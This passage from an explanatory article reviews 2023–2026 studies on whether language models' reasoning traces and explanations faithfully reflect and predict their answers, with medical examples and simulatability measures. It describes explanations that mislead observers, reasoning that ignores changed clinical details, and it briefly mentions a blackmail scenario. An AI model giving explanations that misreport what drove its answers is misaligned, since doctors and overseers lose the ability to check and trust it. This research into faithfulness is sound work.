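The effects are small, though, and some may be noise. For one résumé, two clusters listed the same skills in almost the same words, but one made "yes" 1.9 points less likely and the other made it 3.7 points more likely. The paper describes sentences calling a candidate overqualified as strongly discouraging an interview, but its detailed results for four of the résumés include "So maybe he's overqualified" among the sentences that most encouraged an interview.

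A sentence can also predict an answer without influencing it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Like the hedge in the invented hospital, such a sentence could help a doctor forecast an answer but not work out what would have changed it.

The names affected the decisions although the model's reasoning almost never discussed ethnicity or gender. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to encourage an interview, with a correlation of 0.25. A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the names' effect to the kinds of sentence that appeared. This figure could be too high, because sentences that only announce a decision would also seem to explain it. A hospital could compare many traces in the same way to check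 whether a patient's sex affects a recommendation, even if no single rationale mentioned the patient's sex.

### Steps that can be removed

Another test, which takes less compute, is to delete a sentence and have the model answer again without writing a replacement. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this for 16 models at temperature 0 in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. One of their six tasks was MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

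| Model | Deletions that changed the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 42% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 73% | 26% |

Basu and Chakraborty describe reasoning like Claude's as decorative when its steps can be removed and the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. But the remaining sentences often include the conclusion. In their opening example, the eleventh step names the diagnosis, so the model can still read the answer after the third step is deleted. This shows that the finished text doesn't depend on the third step, but the model might not have reached that diagnosis if it had never written that step.

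A trace may also contain more than one argument for its answer. Two complete, separate arguments are enough to make every sentence removable, because deleting any one sentence leaves at least one argument intact. Only 0.1% of deletions changed GPT-5.4's answers about whether film reviews were positive. Basu and Chakraborty reply that explaining this by multiple arguments would take at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, but this doesn't follow.

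A high percentage of changed answers is also hard to interpret. A model that picked one of four options at random each time would change its answer after 75% of deletions and be right 25% of the time. Nemotron's figures are very close to these, so they may reflect guessing or errors in extracting its answers rather than reliance on its reasoning. Repeating the query with no sentences deleted would show how often the answer changes anyway. In the kidney study, even identical queries at temperature 0 sometimes got different answers.

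Deleting several sentences together helps when a trace repeats an argument. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, removed steps one after another for as long as the answer held, using questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average they removed 46% of the steps, and the answer stayed the same in 86% of cases. When they instead deleted each step on its own, the three most important steps accounted for 65% of the measured effect. They note that two steps making the same point can each look unnecessary in that test, even if the answer depends on one of them.

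So when a doctor compares two rationales, many of the differences between them may not matter. She might disregard a missing sentence about diabetes if the model gives the same answer without it, but she can't tell which sentences affect the answer just by reading them.

### Tests on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) redacted one reasoning step at a time on 100 MedQA questions. About 10% of redactions changed the answers of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models ran at their default settings, so some of these changes may have been due to chance.

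Removing steps harmed more answers than it improved, since average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that it improved answers more often than it harmed them, but they calculated the rate of improvement only for questions the model had originally got wrong, and ChatGPT had got just eight wrong.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 14 models, four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 generated responses. They deleted steps, reordered them or changed decisive words, then had the models continue from the altered reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed, but the question was left intact, so a model could have ignored the altered reasoning and solved it again. The edits were also scripted, and scripted edits understated the effect of reasoning in the blackmail scenario.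 Accuracy can also stay the same while answers to individual questions change, as it can between runs.

The researchers also changed clinical details in the questions. In one case, they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic", and Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the models, 73% of such changes were not reflected in either the reasoning or the answer. Clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after nearly all of the edits they checked, so the unchanged answers were often reasonable, but the reasoning did not reliably reflect what the question said.

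A search found no studies that cut clinical traces at chosen sentences and sampled many continuations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and Afolabi and colleagues' redaction test the closest thing to a solution. Two other projects come close to this kind of resampling. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) has the model start again from scratch on 100 MedQA questions and forbids it to reuse its most typical reasoning. *MamaReason* (2026) checks which diagnosis a saved clinical trace has stated so far, without asking the model to continue. Smolin and Wilder sampled repeatedly after fixed pieces of reasoning about kidney disease, but they didn't replace individual sentences.

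### What a hospital would need

Resampling a trace of 144 sentences would take 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens at the average length in the mathematics experiment. Bogdan and colleagues analyze only the sentences before the answer has settled, which takes fewer tokens. Resampling a 300-token rationale with 15 sentences would take about 240,000 tokens, enough for 800 complete runs on the same patient. A hospital that only wants to know how often the advice changes should use the tokens for complete runs.

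The published experiments also cover few prompts, and the researchers selected the mathematics problems and the résumés because the model's answers varied. If the model gives the same answer for a patient every time, replacing a sentence will rarely change that answer, so nearly every sentence will have an importance score near zero. This wouldn't show that the reasoning was useless, because several lines of reasoning could lead to the same answer.

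The similarity threshold could cause particular trouble in medicine. "Her potassium of 5.2 is tolerable" and "Her potassium of 5.2 is not tolerable" might have very similar embeddings. The method would then discard the second sentence as a copy of the first, although it is the replacement most likely to reverse the advice. Clinicians would need to check a sample of these matches and test whether the same sentences are still identified as important under a stricter or looser threshold.

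A hospital would also need access to the model's reasoning. Xu and colleagues could not examine the reasoning of the three closed models in their study because the text was unavailable. If the hospital ran an open model on its own machines, staff could read its trace and cut it wherever they liked.

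## Whether an explanation helps anyone predict the model

Most doctors will read the explanation that comes with an answer and form an idea of how the model behaves. Researchers can use a simulation test to check whether that idea is right. An observer, either a person or a second model, sees an input and the first model's answer and explanation, then predicts the first model's answer to a changed input. A control observer makes the same prediction without seeing the explanation. If the explanation is useful, observers who read it will predict more accurately than the controls.

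### Generality and precision

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced two measures for free-text explanations. When they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, it answered yes and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and few people there eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered no.

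For each explanation, a language model wrote up to ten related questions. Paid annotators then judged whether the explanation logically implied an answer to each one, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it didn't. If C* is the set of questions that remain, then

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''}\alpha(x', x'')$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = o_{x'}\bigr]$$

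Here α is the similarity of two questions, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers for question x′, and o is the answer the model gives. The bold 1 equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't.

Suppose a model reads the record of a man in his forties with chest pain atypical of heart disease, a flat ST segment on his ECG, and normal blood pressure and cholesterol. It predicts no heart disease and explains that his age counts strongly in his favor. Researchers write ten changed versions of the record, and the explanation implies an answer for eight of them. If the model gives the implied answer for six of the eight, precision is 75%. If the eight differ only by a few years of age, generality is low because the explanation covers a narrow range of patients.

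On yes-or-no questions, predictions based on GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations matched the models' answers about 80% of the time, a measure called precision. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, so the measure can detect bad explanations. It was unrelated to how correct and coherent people found an explanation, so a doctor can't tell which explanations are predictive by how convincing they are.

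But nobody in this study made predictions without an explanation. Random guessing would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, and a well-informed reader might reach 80% without seeing one.

### Subtracting what the observer could guess

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, include the missing control. Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

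$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The two accuracies are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. The denominator is the largest possible gain in accuracy, so an NSG of 1 means that the explanation led to perfect prediction. A negative NSG means that observers predicted less accurately with the explanation than without it.

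In the heart-disease example, suppose an observer correctly predicts the model's answers for 70 of 100 changed records without the explanation. With the explanation, she corrects 14 of her 30 mistakes because she now expects the answer to change when the man is in his sixties. But she gets five records wrong that she had previously predicted correctly, because she overestimates how much age matters when his cholesterol is high. She is now right on 79 records, so the NSG is 9/30, or 30%. The score is a net figure, so it doesn't show that the explanation misled her five times.

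Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of records from each of seven datasets. Three of the datasets were clinical: heart disease, breast cancer recurrence, and the Pima diabetes data also used in the SHAP experiments. The changed record in each pair was a real one from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids medically impossible patients. Five language models served as observers.

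Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The observers were right 64% to 75% of the time without explanations, depending on the model, and 70% to 82% of the time with them. The NSG was lowest for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, at 11.0%, and highest for Gemma 3 4B, at 36.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, so a large commercial model's explanations were not necessarily more helpful than those of a small open model.

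The average NSG was highest on the diabetes data, at 42.8%. It was only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, where some small models' explanations made predictions worse. On breast cancer recurrence, Qwen3-1.7B's explanations had no clear effect. These averages come from short records with a handful of categories, and hospital records are much longer.

### Expecting a change that doesn't come

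Part of the improvement came from observers predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same, observers without the explanation predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases. With the explanation, they did so in 12% to 20%.

This correction can account for much of the gain. Even if the models kept their answer on only half of the pairs, it would explain more than half of the improvement for each of the five observers. If the models kept their answer on 70% of the pairs, it would explain nearly all of the improvement for four of the five. Always predicting that the model will keep its answer would avoid this mistake, so that rule would be a useful second control.

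The correction would do little to help the kidney patient's doctor. She already expects the same answer because the record is the same in both runs, but she needs to know when the answer will change despite that.

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two observers that predicted best without explanations, improved by about five percentage points with them, while the three open models improved by 11 or 12. A specialist who already predicts the model well may therefore benefit less than a newcomer, though none of these observers was a person.

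### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B among the ten models for which they list it. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

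In the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when the changed record differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Changing the tumor grade, which influenced the models' answers most, did not raise the rate. A doctor could therefore have a much better idea of how a model treats tumor grade than of how it treats radiation.

The name overstates what the explanations did, because the definition doesn't require that any observer would have been right without the explanation. If a changed record is confusing enough, all five observers may predict wrongly with or without the explanation. Counting only cases where the explanation turned a right prediction into a wrong one would measure misleading explanations more directly.

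### Does a model know something special about itself?

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
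| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In all five families, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanation than from another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. In one example about whether an employee would leave, GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited several factors, including low salary and age. When her record was changed to show a longer time at the company, only GPT-5.2's explanation led observers to predict GPT-5.2's new answer.

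The table also shows that explanations from a different model family provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The observers could therefore have learned most of what they did from any good model that had reached the same answer.

The remaining advantage could come from a model's general tendencies rather than from the model observing its own computation. If GPT-5.2 generally gives a lot of weight to time at a company, that tendency could shape both its explanation and its answer to the next record. The explanation would then predict the next answer even if it misreported what happened in the first run. That would help a doctor interested in other runs, because a general tendency is more likely to be present in all of them than a detail of one computation.

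### How random variation limits the score

When a model's answers vary by chance, even an observer who knows its probabilities can do no better than predict its more likely answer every time. If p is the probability of "yes" for a given record, the best possible accuracy on that record is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p. Averaging this over all records gives A*, and the highest attainable NSG is

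$$\text{NSG}_{\max} = \frac{A^* - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by running two models many times on every changed record. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual scores of 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest comes from the explanations or how the observers used them.

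These limits also imply that an observer who knew each model's most likely answer for each record would correctly predict about 94% of Qwen's answers and 97% of Gemma's. With two possible answers, two Qwen runs on the same record would then disagree between 6% and 12% of the time. A doctor who always expected the second run to repeat the first would be right 88% to 94% of the time, so a perfect explanation could improve her yes-or-no guesses by at most about six percentage points. It could help her more if she gave probabilities and the explanation showed her which patients the model was unsure about.

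The explanations did not help predict the model. Mayne and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful explanation would include the model's uncertainty about its answer, but they never saw one that did. In a first test, though, explanations were more useful when stated confidence was higher.

Random variation can also make a good explanation look bad. If a model gives its less likely answer to the changed record, an accurate explanation will lead every observer to the wrong prediction. Qwen3-32B gave its less likely answer about 6% of the time, and 7.4% of its explanations counted as highly misleading, so chance may account for a good part of the 7.4%.

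### When people make the predictions

In a January 2026 preprint, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth compared model judges with 28 human volunteers. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and none were chosen for their medical content. They created follow-up questions in seven ways. In three, a language model wrote the questions freely, and in the other four, a specific change was made to the original question, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

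| Observer | Average accuracy gain from explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker model judge | 30 to 32 percentage points |
| Stronger model judge | 15 to 16 percentage points |
| Human volunteers | 2 percentage points |

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Each phase had about 700 predictions, so the accuracy gain is about 14 more correct answers and could be due to chance. The abstract nevertheless calls the improvement consistent for both people and model judges.

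So a doctor who reads an explanation may feel much surer about the model without predicting it much better. The volunteers answered each question before and after they saw the explanation, so some of the added confidence might come from considering the question twice. A group that answered twice without seeing an explanation would show how much of it does.

The judges' gains may be large partly because they first decided whether they could infer an answer, whereas the volunteers always had to guess. On one type of follow-up, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than tossing a coin. An explanation could raise such a score simply by making the judge answer more often.

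Model judges were also poor substitutes for the volunteers, matching their predictions on only about 60% of the questions that both answered. Mayne and colleagues used only models as observers, so their results call for caution too. Their tasks may suit people better, since it is easier for a reader to remember that age counts in a patient's favor than to apply a remark about Aristotle to a new question. We can't tell whether they do until someone repeats the clinical tests with doctors.

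The volunteers' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion that the follow-up question also involved. They had more trouble when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

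For the kidney patient, "I would withhold the drug because her filtration rate is below 15" gives the doctor a rule she can apply to the next patient, unlike "Her kidneys are weak and her potassium needs watching." But she could not tell from the first explanation whether the model applies its rule every time it is given the same record.

### Attributions against written reasoning

In June, Hong and Roth (2026) compared kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They gave three small open models passages from Wikipedia and 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. GPT-5 mini saw a model's answer to the first question and had to predict that model's answer to the second.

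The researchers produced feature attributions with a method that alters parts of the passage and records how the answer changes. They then used a template to put the result into words, for example that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence or word. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Gain across the three models, in percentage points |
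|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Short justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Attributions to whole sentences were more useful for predicting the model than the models' own short justifications, even though the justifications sounded more natural. Naming single words didn't help at all. A list of the top laboratory values is more like the single words than the sentences, because it shows which values mattered but not how the model used them. Applying these numbers to SHAP lists would still be risky, because each feature in a table of laboratory values has a clear meaning on its own.

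The large gain from step-by-step reasoning may come partly from cases where the reasoning already contains the answer to the next question. In the researchers' example of a success, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already includes the conclusion that the passage doesn't mention such an office, so the judge needed only to copy it. One model's reasoning also helped the judge predict the other two models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the others, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

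This conflicts with a result from Mayne and colleagues, who found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for users were more predictive than their reasoning traces. But the two studies used very different texts and different tasks. Qwen's traces averaged 722 words, against 135 for its explanations, so the useful part may have been hard to find. Two heart-disease records share nearly all their features, so a short account of which ones matter covers most of what an observer needs, while two questions about a passage can depend on different facts, and longer reasoning is more likely to mention both.

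The January study and Chen and colleagues found little difference between reasoning written before an answer and a justification written afterwards. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a longer or more detailed explanation will better predict the model's output on the hospital's own cases.

### Medical advice in free text

Doctors often want advice in sentences, which is harder to score than a yes or no. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested summaries of news articles and answers to patients' questions from the Taiwan e-Hospital website. They had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation of its medical advice into details about the patient and suggested actions. They then changed the question while keeping those details and counted how many of the suggested actions appeared in the new advice.

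Suppose a patient has had a runny nose for three months, and the explanation recommends an allergy test and a nasal spray. If a changed version of the question mentions the same symptom but the new advice includes only the spray, precision is 50%.

Human scorers measured precision at 81% to 89% for the news summaries but 51% to 59% for the medical advice. In a larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, precision for the medical advice was 46% to 66%. So when the question changed, about half of the actions a reader would expect from the explanation appeared.

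This score and the one for the diabetes records measure different things, although this one looks much worse. NSG compares predictions with and without an explanation, while this precision has no control. An explanation with a precision of 55% could still help readers a great deal if they would have predicted hardly any of the advice without it.

The medical evaluation also had technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, and only 52 of its 90 changed questions kept all the patient details they were supposed to. The annotators were students without medical training. As a check, the researchers gave the model its original explanation along with the changed question, and precision rose to 100%. They conclude that the scores were low because the model did not follow its explanations.

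Sometimes the model was probably right not to give the expected advice. In one of the researchers' examples, a person with chest pain during exercise adds that he has started taking a supplement high in caffeine. Good advice would now be different, but a score that expects the original advice would count the change as a failure.

Repeated runs would also have shown how much of the first run's advice reappears when the question stays the same. For example, ChatGPT's second knee-replacement checklist repeated 91% of the necessary topics in its first. If advice on the Taiwanese questions overlaps by 60% between two runs on the same question, a precision of 55% is close to the best any explanation could achieve. If the overlap is 90%, that precision means the explanations predict the advice poorly.

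### What changing the patient leaves out

All five studies change the input, and the main results of Mayne and colleagues use one output per record. A model can therefore do well on the test even if its answers to a single patient are unpredictable.

Suppose a model answers "sepsis" in 70% of runs when lactate is high and never when it is normal. Its explanation for one patient cites her high lactate. From this, an observer will correctly predict that the answer would be "no sepsis" if her lactate were normal, so the explanation scores high. But the observer can't tell from it that three in ten runs on her actual record would also answer "no sepsis".

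Conversely, a hedge like the one in the invented hospital helps predict repeat runs, but it could score badly on changed records if it doesn't show which laboratory value would change the answer.

In a further test with Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues found that the gain from the explanation fell as they allowed more features to change. We can't extrapolate this trend to repeat runs, where no features change, because the first run's answer already predicts the second's well.

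Their design would be easy to extend to the direct test on repeat runs because they already had many answers from two models to the same records, and three of their datasets were clinical.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

An explanation can also influence another model's answer if that model reads it. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning about a problem to other models in place of their own. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's note and calculates a clinical value.

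At baseline, pairs of models gave the same answer to 25% of the problems on average. When they shared reasoning, agreement rose to as much as 66%. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini delete only the sentences in the reasoning that stated the final answer, so that the models could not copy it.

Deleting the stated answer may not remove much information when the explanation contains a calculation. Suppose the first model is correcting a patient's sodium for high blood sugar and writes that the result is 130 + 0.024 × (400 − 100). Even if o4-mini deletes the next sentence, which gives the answer as 137.2, any model that does the arithmetic correctly will get the same answer. If the first model misread the blood sugar as 500, the others will all answer 139.6 unless they check the note.

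The models often agreed on wrong answers. Their average accuracy was at most 41% in every condition, so on average two models could both be right at most 41% of the time. When agreement was 66%, at least 25% of all pairs of answers must therefore have matched on a wrong value. Reasoning from a weak model could also lower a stronger model's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the problems right with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model.

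A whole trace seems to influence a model more than a single borrowed sentence, which models in the resampling experiments often ignored. The trace can even matter more than which model is answering. Pal and colleagues compared a model's answer when it always chose the most likely next word with its answer when it sampled its words, and the two matched only about 20% to 50% of the time. Different models reading the same trace could therefore agree more often than one model did with itself across two runs.

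The researchers also used an ensemble method to build reasoning that several models would be likely to generate. Two models propose the next piece of text, up to 15 tokens long. A third model picks the piece to which it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, and adds it to the reasoning. These steps repeat until one of the first two models stops.

The best ensembles produced more agreement than reasoning from any single model, but accuracy was 38% to 40%, about the same as with reasoning from the better single models. This is unsurprising, because a model can assign high probability to text containing a mistake it would have made itself. Training can have a similar effect. When the researchers trained a small DeepSeek model on these calculations, its reasoning raised agreement among the five models from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

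Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated four versions of the reasoning for clarity, ease of following and their confidence that they understood it. They tended to prefer the versions that led models to agree, though four versions are too few to establish a pattern. The participants did not predict any answers, because many lacked the medical knowledge to work with the calculations. Reasoning that is easy to follow can lead a doctor to the same wrong answer as the models, so high ratings are not a recommendation to rely on it.

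In this experiment, the other models received the first model's reasoning before they answered. That reasoning caused agreement to rise from 25% to 66%, but the rise doesn't show how well it would predict answers the models gave without it. Hong and Roth's June study did measure prediction when it used Llama's reasoning to predict the answers of models that never received it.

If a hospital sends one model's rationale about the kidney patient to a second model for checking, the second model may agree only because it followed that rationale. The same problem arises when a second run of the same model reviews the first. To get an independent answer, the hospital should send the second model only the record and compare the rationales afterwards.
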